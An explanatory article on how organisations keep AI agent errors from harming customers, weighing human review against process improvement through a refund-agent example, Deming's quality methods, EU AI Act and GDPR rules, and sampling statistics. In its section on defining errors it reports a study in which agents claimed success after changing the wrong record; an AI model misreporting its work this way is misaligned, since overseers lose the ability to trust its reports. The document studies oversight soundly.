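# Human review of AI actions or process improvement: how to keep AI errors from doing harm

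## Two ways to keep AI errors from doing harm

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, for example by running commands or sending payments. Because agents act, a mistake can cost a customer money before anyone has looked at it. An organisation that uses an agent can limit the damage in two ways. The first is human review, often called keeping a "human in the loop", in which a person checks each proposed action and can stop or change it before it takes effect. The second is process improvement, in which the organisation repeatedly measures the agent's errors, finds their causes and changes the system so that the errors recur less often.

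Many laws and compliance policies rely on human review. Process improvement comes from quality engineering, which manufacturers developed to keep defective goods from reaching customers. In that field, inspection means examining finished items and removing the bad ones, so human review is inspection of AI actions. Most systems use both methods, so the practical choice is how much of each to use and where.

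### A refund agent that gets 2% wrong

Suppose a company's AI agent decides 10,000 refund claims a month and gets 200 wrong. It pays some claims that the company's rules exclude and rejects others that it should pay. Its error rate p, the share of its actions that are wrong before any review, is 2%.

The company could hire a reviewer to read every decision before the money moves. Suppose the reviewer stops and corrects 120 of the 200 wrong decisions. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer or automated check stops, so here it is 60%. The other 80 wrong decisions, called escaped errors, reach customers.

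The same sum works for any volume. Out of N actions, pN are wrong. The reviewer stops c × pN of them, which leaves pN(1 − c). Dividing by N gives escaped errors as a share of all actions:

p(1 − c) = 0.02 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.008

That is 0.8%, or 80 claims in 10,000.

The company could instead drop the reviewer and have its staff study the 200 errors. They might discover that the agent misreads dates on scanned receipts, or that the written refund policy contradicts itself about sale items. Suppose they fix these causes and others until the agent gets only 0.8% of claims wrong. With nobody checking, c is zero and the formula reduces to p, so 80 wrong decisions a month again reach customers.

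The two results are equal only in that one number. Each month, the reviewer has to read 10,000 files to stop 120 errors, or about 83 files per error. The reviewer will also stop some correct actions. A correct action stopped by a reviewer or automated check is a false alarm, and a reviewer who wrongly stops just 1% of the agent's 9,800 correct decisions produces 98 false alarms a month, nearly as many as the errors caught. False alarms do not appear in p(1 − c), so a reviewer who stopped all 10,000 decisions, refusals as well as payments, would have a perfect catch rate despite 9,800 false alarms. The formula also leaves out the time that process improvement takes. Until the staff have found and fixed the causes, an agent without a reviewer sends out up to 200 wrong decisions a month. Finally, a wrong refund of $5 counts as much in the formula as one of $5,000.

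### Where the person stands

Approving each action is only one of the jobs a person can have around an AI system. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) list three approaches: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* defines them in plain terms that apply easily to the refund desk.

| Position | What the person does | At the refund desk |
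| --- | --- | --- |
| In the loop | Approves each decision before it takes effect | No refund goes out until a clerk accepts it |
| On the loop | Monitors the system in real time and can intervene | Refunds go out at once; a supervisor watches them and can halt the agent |
| In command | Sets goals and limits, and judges overall results | A manager sets the largest refund the agent may grant and reads the monthly error rate |

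Only the clerk is doing human review, but all three people take part in human oversight, the wider legal term for any arrangement by which people can understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system. Some authorities define oversight more narrowly. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, covers automated decisions whether or not AI makes them. In that paper, oversight means that at least one human operator actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The clerk and the supervisor meet that definition, but a manager who reads monthly figures probably does not, although process improvement depends on someone doing that job.

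People use "in the loop" and "on the loop" inconsistently. The vocabulary appeared early in the discussion of autonomous weapons. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that defined human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force only on a human command. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, includes the complaint that many people who say "in the loop" never specify which loop they mean. Software engineers have since given "on the loop" a second meaning. For Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, a person in the loop who dislikes an agent's output fixes the output, while a person on the loop changes the instructions and checks that produced it. A contract or policy that promises a human "on the loop" could therefore mean either a supervisor watching a screen or a person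 improving the process.

People also change how they oversee a tool as they get used to it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a February 2026 Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let the agent run without approving its steps in about 20% of sessions, while users with experience of roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% to 9%. This pattern is consistent with users watching for problems instead of approving each step. The figures do not measure whether more errors went uncaught as a result.

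### From the telephone factory to the AI agent

In the early 1920s, quality control at Western Electric, which manufactured equipment for the Bell telephone system, meant inspecting finished products and removing the defective ones. Walter Shewhart, who worked for Bell, proposed an addition to inspection in a memorandum that the US standards institute NIST dates to 16 May 1924. He sketched the first control chart, which plots an error rate over time with limits that separate ordinary variation from a change in the process. *The First Control Chart*, by Hunter, reprints the memorandum's text, in which Shewhart offers the chart as a better form of inspection report. The founding tool of process improvement therefore began as a way to get more information out of inspection. Two of Shewhart's colleagues, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, then worked out how far inspectors can judge a whole batch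 from a sample.

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician, taught these methods to Japanese managers from 1950. Deming (1971), in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, divided the causes of defects into two kinds. Special causes affect a particular worker or machine, and the worker can usually find and remove them. Common causes, such as unsuitable materials or poor instructions, are faults of the system that affect everyone, and only management can remove them. He showed a chart of 20 operators doing much the same job, whose defect rates all varied around a stable 2%, the same as the refund agent's rate. Deming argued that the operators could not do any better, and that the rate would stay at 2% unless management found the common causes.

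Another of Deming's cases is even closer to that of an AI agent. One skilled worker stencilled the figures onto the dials for the output of 100 other workers. Her manager insisted that every dial she spoiled could have been a good one, and Deming agreed. But her weekly count of spoiled dials was statistically steady, so she could not lower it by trying harder. The manager could accept the rate or redesign the operation. The owner of an AI agent has much the same choice if the agent can handle any single claim correctly on a second attempt but still gets 2% wrong month after month.

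Deming later condensed his advice to managers into 14 points. In *Out of the Crisis* (1982), the third begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality" and then recommends building quality into the product from the start. Curious Cat's *Cease Dependence on Inspection* quotes his line "you burn the toast, I'll scrape," with which he mocked the older practice of relying on inspection.

Deming accepted that some situations, such as those where safety is at stake, may require checking every item, though admirers often quote his third point as if it abolished inspection. He gave a formula for weighing the cost of inspection against the cost of a missed defect. *Deming's Point 3 of 14* (Baudin, 2012) points out that he also made exceptions for work that nobody knew how to do without error, such as making integrated circuits or doing calculations and other paperwork in a bank. He considered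 mistakes in bank work "inevitable but intolerable". Baudin finds the bank example odd now that computers settle utility bills without human help, though he would still expect a person to validate an occasional transfer of $300,000 from Russia to the US. Refund claims are much like bank paperwork, so Deming's exception could also cover human review of refunds.

In 2026 several writers applied the third point to AI. *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System* is the most sweeping attempt. It is an unsigned essay on Futurium, a forum that the European Commission hosts (the views are the author's own). The author describes current AI safety work as inspection, in which developers attack their models to expose faults, run test suites and filter outputs, all after the faults have formed. The author argues that inspection cannot keep up because AI systems reach hundreds of millions of users within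 months, meet requests that no tester imagined, and have internal workings that even their builders can barely read. The author proposes a technique from their own team for stabilising a model's internal state, but the essay contains no results for it. A commenter, Remy Wehrung, accepted the diagnosis but replied that high-stakes industries usually end up combining sound design, monitoring during operation and later oversight.

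*Retire the Verify Button* (Anand S, 2026) offers more practical advice. Anand had recommended putting a "verify" button on AI-generated news cards, but a request for daily cards covering every postal district in Mumbai meant hundreds of checks a day. He proposes measuring how often the system is right before dropping any checks, verifying risky outputs carefully and low-stakes ones lightly, and checking a random sample of the rest to see whether accuracy changes. He would also have a second AI model look for errors, because the errors of two models had a correlation of only about 20% in his test. He still checks the output of new systems by hand. Measurement can also rule out a project. When a client wanted personal information removed from 3 million images with no leaks, Anand calculated that even 99.9% accuracy could leave about 3,000 images exposed, and told the client it could not be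 done.

### The case for each method

Supporters of human review point out that a reviewer can stop an individual error, such as a wrong refund, immediately and without knowing why the agent made it. A reviewer can also notice a kind of error that nobody thought to test for. The EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind because the operator can still step in before an output takes effect. Review needs no engineering project, so a company can start it on the agent's first day and limit it to decisions where a mistake would be expensive. A reviewer's salary may be small compared with the loss from one bad action. Review also puts a person with the power to say no at a known point in the process, so a customer who disputes a refund can ask who approved the decision. Singapore's government takes this approach in its January 2026 framework for AI agents. According to MDDI's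 *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, organisations should make people meaningfully accountable by defining significant checkpoints that require human approval.

Advocates of process improvement answer that inspectors miss things and that adding more of them helps less than expected. In apenwarr's *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (2026), Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the software company Tailscale, argues that the first team of reviewers relaxes because a second will look, the second goes easy on its colleagues, and the people making the product leave quality to both. Two checks that each catch 90% of defects therefore let through more than the expected 1 in 100. Removing a cause of errors protects every later claim. Review costs also grow with each action the agent takes, and review causes delay. Pennarun's rule of thumb, for which he admits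 he knows no theoretical basis, is that every layer of approval makes a process ten times slower, with nearly all the added time spent waiting. On accountability, Deming held that statistics show whether a fault belongs to the worker or to management, and that blaming workers for common causes demoralises them and fixes nothing. A measured error rate also gives managers a figure they can defend. tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (2026) warns that if engineers review only whatever catches their eye, the defect rate could double next month without anyone knowing.

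A company can combine human review with process improvement. If someone records the 120 wrong decisions that the refund reviewer stops each month, staff can see what goes wrong. If many involve misread receipts, they know where to start. Deming wanted inspection results to go quickly back to the workers and, in summary, to management. apenwarr goes further and defines a code reviewer's job as making each kind of review comment unnecessary in future. Baudin says the big car manufacturers kept inspection after Deming's campaign but changed its main function from filtering out bad units to controlling the process and learning from it. Regulators have begun to ask for the combination too. In May 2026 the EDPS (2026) issued a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions. According to the law firm DLA Piper, it covers an operator's authority to override the system as well as performance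 indicators and root-cause analysis after failures.

If the company lowers the agent's error rate to 0.8% and keeps a reviewer who still catches 60% of the remaining errors, the formula gives an escaped error rate of 0.008 × 0.4, or 0.32%. That is 32 wrong refunds a month, compared with 80 under either method alone. But the reviewer's catch rate could fall below 60%, because the staff may well have removed the errors that were easiest to see, and a reviewer who sees one wrong claim in 125 instead of one in 50 may read less closely.

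## Find out where the law requires a human reviewer

A company cannot choose its mix of human review and process improvement on cost alone, because the law partly determines that mix for some decisions. Few laws require a person to approve every AI decision, though compliance policies are often written as if they do. More often, the law requires that someone be able to step in, or that the system's maker measure and reduce its errors. Some rules apply only when no person takes part in a decision, so companies have a reason to add a reviewer even if the reviewer catches no errors.

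Whether the law requires a human reviewer largely depends on what the AI decides. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I), and systems built for the purposes listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas such as employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. Refunds for shop goods are not on the list, so the Act does not require a human overseer for the refund agent. If the company started offering payment by instalments and had the agent decide which customers qualify, the agent would belong to a high-risk system, because evaluating a person's creditworthiness is on the list. Handing the credit check to a second agent would not change this, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*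 (2026) treat linked agents as one system if their actions together serve a listed purpose.

The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. A company that builds its own credit agent is both.

### What the AI Act requires of people

The European Commission publishes the amended Act online, article by article. Under *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people to whom the deployer assigns this work must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

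- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing it against other evidence
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular case not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

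An overseer can have all five abilities without approving each decision. A supervisor who watches the credit agent's approvals and refusals, and can reverse them or halt the agent, could satisfy the article. But oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a regulator might still expect a person to approve some loans individually, such as unusually large ones.

The Act requires overseers to know about automation bias, but it does not require anyone to show that they resist it, and it sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. A reviewer who has taken a course on automation bias and still catches only 10% of errors may therefore formally comply. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer has recognised automation bias, and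 that tests of compliance will be complex.

The Act does require case-by-case checking for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If each of them catches 60% of false matches and their misses are independent, 16% of false matches (0.4 × 0.4) get through, compared with 40% after one check. The gain shrinks if the second person relies on the first, as Pennarun says code reviewers do, so it matters that the two checks are separate. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

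Police still face a different restriction when they use such a system on recorded footage. Under *Article 26*, they need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority to search for a particular suspect, either beforehand or within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a suspect. They also may not rely on the match alone to make a decision that has adverse legal effects for someone.

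Article 26 requires deployers in general to assign oversight to people who have competence, training, authority and support. Deployers may organise the work as they like within the provider's instructions, and the Act itself doesn't set how many overseers they need or how many files each may handle. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

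If a deployer has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator without undue delay. A clerk who notices that the credit agent refuses every applicant from one postcode must therefore be able to reach someone with the authority to switch it off, because reversing the refusals one at a time would not meet the duty to suspend use.

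### What the AI Act requires of the process

The provider's duties are much closer to quality engineering. Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs through the AI system's whole life. The provider must identify and estimate foreseeable risks, evaluate further risks that appear in data from actual use, and adopt measures against them. The article in effect ranks these measures, starting with design, through which providers must eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible. Controls are for the risks they cannot eliminate. Providers must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

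Article 14 fits this order because it directs human oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Deming's third point sets the same priority.

Before selling the system, the provider must define metrics and probabilistic thresholds and then test the system against them. For the credit agent, a threshold might be that no more than 2% of its decisions depart from the lender's written criteria in a test on 5,000 past applications. The Act lets the provider choose the threshold, as long as the remaining risk is acceptable.

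*Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics in the instructions for use. This gives the deployer a first estimate of the error rate p before its staff review any cases. The estimate comes from the provider's tests, so it may not hold for the deployer's own customers. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs to later decisions.

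*Article 17* also requires the provider to have a quality management system. The provider must write down its procedures for design control, data management, incident reporting and changes to the system. It must also specify how often it tests before, during and after development, and which managers and staff are responsible for what. A small company may do this on a smaller scale. A draft European standard, prEN 18286, turns the article into controls that an auditor can check. According to the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, providers that follow the standard will have a presumption of conformity once the EU has adopted it and cited it in its Official Journal.

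*Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance, including data from deployers, for as long as the system is in use. *Recital 155*, part of the Act's preamble, explains that this is so that providers can improve their systems from experience and correct faults in time. Providers need data such as a credit clerk's record of overridden decisions.

The Act does not let providers substitute one method for the other. A provider must make human oversight possible even if its system has a very low error rate, and having customers who employ excellent reviewers does not exempt it from testing, documenting and monitoring the system.

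### When the AI Act's duties start

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on the website euaiact.com, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, sets out:

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | Amended start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
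| AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the new timetable to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. Some guidance will still arrive late. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue its template for the Article 72 monitoring plan, three months before the Annex III duties begin.

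Under a further transition rule, Annex III systems on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the duties only if someone substantially modifies them after that date, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A provider that launches a credit agent in mid-2027 could therefore remain exempt for years and would have a reason to put off major repairs. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the systems are modified.

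### Decisions without a human under the GDPR

Data protection law already applies, and it comes closer than the AI Act to a general requirement for a human decision-maker. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A decision about a $5 refund almost certainly wouldn't count, but one about a $5,000 refund might.

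A company may automate such a decision only if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

This intervention comes after the AI has decided, so a small team that reads only contested cases can provide it. But hardly anyone contests a loan that they should not have received, so a lender cannot estimate its error rate from appeals.

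The EU's Court of Justice extended the reach of Article 22 in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained the method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the decision was the lender's. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the lender cannot explain the score and the agency, which can, would not count as having decided anything. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

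After SCHUFA, placing a clerk at the end of a process does not necessarily make the decision a human one. If a lender's clerks follow an outside agent's score in nearly every case, the supplier of the score may itself need one of the three exceptions. The court gave no percentage for when a lender draws "strongly" on a score, so companies have to judge that themselves.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. The proposed text lists when a company may rely on solely automated decisions and specifies that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The fact that a loan officer could have made a decision would then not by itself prevent an online lender from automating it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal moves the article away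 from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The member states appear to have had doubts too. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of their first compromise text no longer contained the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states had agreed their position on the package. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site gdpr-omnibus.eu's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The existing Article 22 stays in force until the Council and the Parliament agree on a text.

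### What counts as human involvement

The GDPR does not define "solely". In joint guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK and California have since written their own tests into law.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can add detail by regulation. The Act now lets companies automate most significant decisions if they inform people and let them give their views, get a human to intervene and contest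 the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

California's test is more concrete. The state's privacy regulator has issued rules on technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Human involvement takes a system outside the rules only if the reviewer:

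- knows how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision
- reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

Suppose one clerk has to sign off 10,000 instalment applications a month. Working 20 eight-hour days, the clerk has less than 58 seconds for each. The clerk may have the authority to overrule the agent and know what its scores mean, but can hardly analyse the score and the applicant's file in that time. The company would probably fail the second condition. It would then have to give customers a notice before it uses the agent, an explanation on request, and a right to opt out, which it can replace with an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act lists what an overseer must be able to do, whereas the California test also covers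 what the reviewer does in each case.

Colorado's 2024 AI act let people appeal adverse decisions in fields such as lending and employment, and the appeal had to include human review if technically feasible. The act also required deployers to run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact. The legislature later delayed the start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, and in March 2026 a working group convened by the governor proposed replacing the act with a narrower law on automated decisions from January 2027. A company with customers in Colorado should therefore base its review process on the latest version of the statute rather than the 2024 text.

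### When a reviewer takes a system outside a rule

Rules that apply only when no human is involved can favour the worse of two lenders. Suppose both start with an agent that gets 200 of 10,000 credit decisions wrong. One lender hires a clerk who approves whatever the agent proposes. All 200 errors reach customers, but the lender can claim that a person decides and that Article 22 therefore does not apply. The other lender finds the causes of the errors, reduces the number of errors to 80 and employs no clerk. It must qualify for an exception under Article 22 and, in most cases, offer human intervention as well. The first lender's claim should fail, but only if a regulator examines how the clerk works.

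The best reply to this example is that Article 22 protects more than accuracy. An applicant with an unusual history may want to put their case to someone who can depart from the usual criteria, and a low average error rate does not give them that. Because the rule applies when no human is involved in the decision, it also encourages companies to keep a human reviewer. The reply is convincing only if the reviewer really makes the decision, which is hard for outsiders to check.

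In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word, modelled on "greenwashing", to mean presenting a system in the best light by mentioning a human without specifying their role. They see one incentive for this in the GDPR's focus on solely automated decisions, since most AI systems probably fall outside that category. They see another in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. They also cite Ben Green's warning that oversight policies can legitimise flawed algorithms.

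The paper makes an argument about language and incentives but doesn't count how many companies behave this way. It also goes too far in suggesting that people have no GDPR protection once a human is involved. They lose the safeguards specific to automated decisions but keep their general rights, such as the rights to see and correct their data. The paper's advice to ask how the human affects decisions, and what evidence there is of this, would still expose the clerk who approves everything.

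US law on medical software contains a similar exemption, but it depends on how the maker designs the product. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among other criteria, the software must let the clinician "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on them. A program that warns of drug interactions and displays the guideline and patient data behind each warning might qualify, but software that analyses medical images cannot.

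The exemption encourages makers to show the reasons for a recommendation, which reviewers need to catch errors. But it depends on what the software makes possible and what its maker intends, not on whether busy clinicians read those reasons. If the software qualifies, its maker also avoids the FDA's quality-system rules for devices. The possibility that a clinician will review the advice therefore replaces a duty to control the process, and nobody has to measure how many errors the clinician catches.

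According to the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, a provider cannot make a listed use low-risk simply by requiring a human to take part, because the system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. *Article 6* does exempt some systems within the listed areas, such as those that only prepare an assessment or improve the result of work a person has already completed. A human role can help a provider prove that its system does no more than that. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. Systems that profile people never qualify, which rules out most credit scoring.

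The guidelines carry little legal weight for now. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026 without a timetable for adoption, and that even the final version will not bind the courts.

A company that wants to rely on a reviewer to change its legal position should therefore be able to prove what the reviewer does. Records of how long each review took, which documents the reviewer opened and how often the outcome changed would help under the UK and California tests and under Article 22.

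### Which kind of duty applies

The table groups the main rules by what they require. The last column shows whether a company can avoid the duty by involving a human in the original decision.

| Duty | Rule | What it requires | Does human involvement lift it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review each case | AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people separately verify each remote biometric match; the law may waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum | No |
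| Review each case | AI Act, Article 26(10) | Police take no decision with adverse legal effects on the basis of a match from recorded footage alone | No |
| Review each case | GDPR, Article 22 | A person takes part in each significant decision, unless the contract, legal or consent exception applies | Meaningful involvement satisfies it |
| Be able to intervene | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent people with authority can understand, monitor, override and stop a high-risk system | No |
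| Be able to intervene | GDPR, Article 22(3), and the UK's 2025 Act | People can obtain human intervention and contest an automated decision | Yes, if meaningful |
| Be able to intervene | California's rules | People can opt out or, if the business prefers, appeal to a human | Yes, if the reviewer meets all three conditions |
| Control the process | AI Act, Articles 9, 15, 17 and 72 | The provider manages risks, declares accuracy, runs a quality system and monitors performance after sale | No |
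| Control the process | FDA rules for medical devices | The maker meets device requirements, including those on quality systems | Yes, if clinicians can independently review the basis for the advice and the software meets the other criteria |

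## Measure how often the AI is wrong

A company has to know the agent's error rate, p, before it can choose between human review and process improvement. To measure p, it needs a definition of an error, a random sample of cases and people who can judge them.

### Decide what counts as an error

An agent's own account of what it did is a poor guide to whether it did the task correctly. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested language models on 507 simulated business tasks and graded each attempt by checking the resulting records. For example, a partial refund passed only if the order and the refund were correct and no other customer's record had changed. Many failed attempts ended normally after valid actions, and in some the agent reported success after changing the wrong record.

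The refund company can use the same approach. A decision is wrong if the resulting records differ from what the written policy requires, given the documents in the file that day. This covers wrong refusals, wrong amounts and double payments, but not slips that the agent corrects before they have any effect. But sending one customer's receipt to another is also an error, even if the refund is right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between a malformed command that the agent recovers from and an unauthorised disclosure.

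Some claims have no right answer because the policy contradicts itself. Judges should mark these as unclear and the company should count them separately, or the error rate will depend on which judge reviews each claim. Professional test-makers have this problem too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known customer service test because earlier researchers had found faults, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

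The definition should also grade errors by how much harm they do and whether the company can undo them:

| Grade | Example | Can the company undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | The agent pays $5 too much | Yes, but it would cost more than $5 |
| Moderate | The agent refuses a valid $200 claim | Yes, if someone notices |
| Severe | The agent pays $5,000 to a fraudster | Probably not |

Rabanser and colleagues give violations of low, medium and high severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so four low-severity errors count as much as one high-severity error. That makes little sense when the amounts at stake are $5 and $5,000. They also leave severity out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. A company can avoid the weighting problem by reporting a separate error rate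 for each severity level.

### Draw the sample at random and judge it blind

Sampling review means checking a random share of actions to estimate the error rate rather than to stop every error. The company should draw the sample from the full log of decisions, including refusals, not from complaints. If a reviewer already corrects some decisions, the judges should assess what the agent originally proposed, because p is the error rate before review.

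A simple random sample will often miss rare, severe errors. If 5 of the 200 wrong decisions each month are severe, a sample of 500 claims will contain none of them about 78% of the time. The company can therefore sample large claims more heavily, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 claims are large. The judges find 10 errors in 200 large claims (5%) and 6 in 300 small ones (2%). Simply adding these up gives 16 errors in 500, or 3.2%. Weighting each rate by its share of all claims gives the right estimate:

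0.04 × 5% + 0.96 × 2% = 2.1%

The judges should see the customer's documents and the refund policy, and write down the correct decision before they learn what the agent decided. They shouldn't see the agent's reasoning yet, because a fluent explanation can make a wrong refund look right. The company should still keep that reasoning for the staff who later look for the causes of errors.

Judges make mistakes as well. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, wrote that measurement is itself a process, "the product of which is figures", and that it needs the same statistical control as production. Suppose the judges miss 20% of the agent's errors and wrongly mark 1% of its correct decisions as errors. With a true error rate of 2%, they will report:

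0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.6%

More than a third of the reported errors are then mistakes by the judges. If the true rate falls to 0.1%, the same judges will report about 1.1%, which is eleven times the true rate.

AI judges are cheaper but can have the same fault. Li and colleagues used two AI judges to check whether the simulated customers in their tests had kept to the facts they were given. Two people reviewed 120 of the verdicts and mostly agreed where the judges had found no problem, but much less often where the judges had found one. A second person should therefore check every case that a judge marks as an error, which takes little time because there are few, and a random sample of the cases that passed.

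### How many cases are enough

An AI may still make errors even if a sample of its work contains none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons reporting operations without complications (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995).

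| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time at 500 checks a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% or more | 300 | Under a month |
| 0.1% or more | 3,000 | 6 months |
| 0.01% or more | 30,000 | 5 years |

The table assumes that the judges find no errors. One error in 3,000 cases raises the upper bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Even an agent with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% bound, has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 3,000 cases, so a company that wants to show that its error rate is low should plan for a larger sample. If the judges miss 20% of errors, finding none in 3,000 cases is only as strong as evidence as finding none in 2,400 cases with judges who miss nothing.

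Running the same cases repeatedly is no substitute for testing more cases. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) splits the uncertainty in a test score into two parts. One comes from the agent's varying behaviour on the same task and shrinks with more attempts. The other comes from differences between tasks and shrinks only with more tasks. If the refund agent always fails on the same kinds of claim, the company learns no more about the agent's error rate by running 300 claims ten times each than by running them once. Even if all 3,000 results were clean, the 3/n rule would support only an error rate below 1%, because n would still be 300.

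The upper bound is also a bad estimate of the actual rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations. They prefer to combine the sample with what is already known about the risk. People may disagree about what is known about a new agent, and its supplier has an interest in the answer. A company can use the 3/n bound to test a claim such as "fewer than 1 in 1,000" and a best estimate to calculate expected losses.

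### Plot the error rate over time

Suppose the refund company checks 500 random claims a month and has found an average error rate of 2%. A control chart shows how far the monthly figure can stray from 2% by chance. The usual limits lie three standard deviations either side of the average, as in ELFT's *P Chart Formulas* (2017), a guide from an NHS trust in London:

standard deviation = √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500) = 0.0063

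upper limit = 0.02 + 3 × 0.0063 = 0.039

lower limit = 0.02 − 3 × 0.0063 = 0.001

The upper limit of about 3.9% corresponds to 19.4 errors, so 20 or more errors in a sample signal that something has changed. At the lower end, only a sample with no errors is a signal, and it could mean that the agent has improved or that the judges have stopped paying attention.

Anything from 1 to 19 errors is ordinary variation. The judges may find 6 errors in March and 14 in April by chance, so that rise alone doesn't show that the agent has become worse. A result outside the range suggests a special cause, such as a new receipt format or an updated model. An agent with a steady 2% error rate would exceed 19 errors by chance in about one in 320 samples, or once in 27 years of monthly checks.

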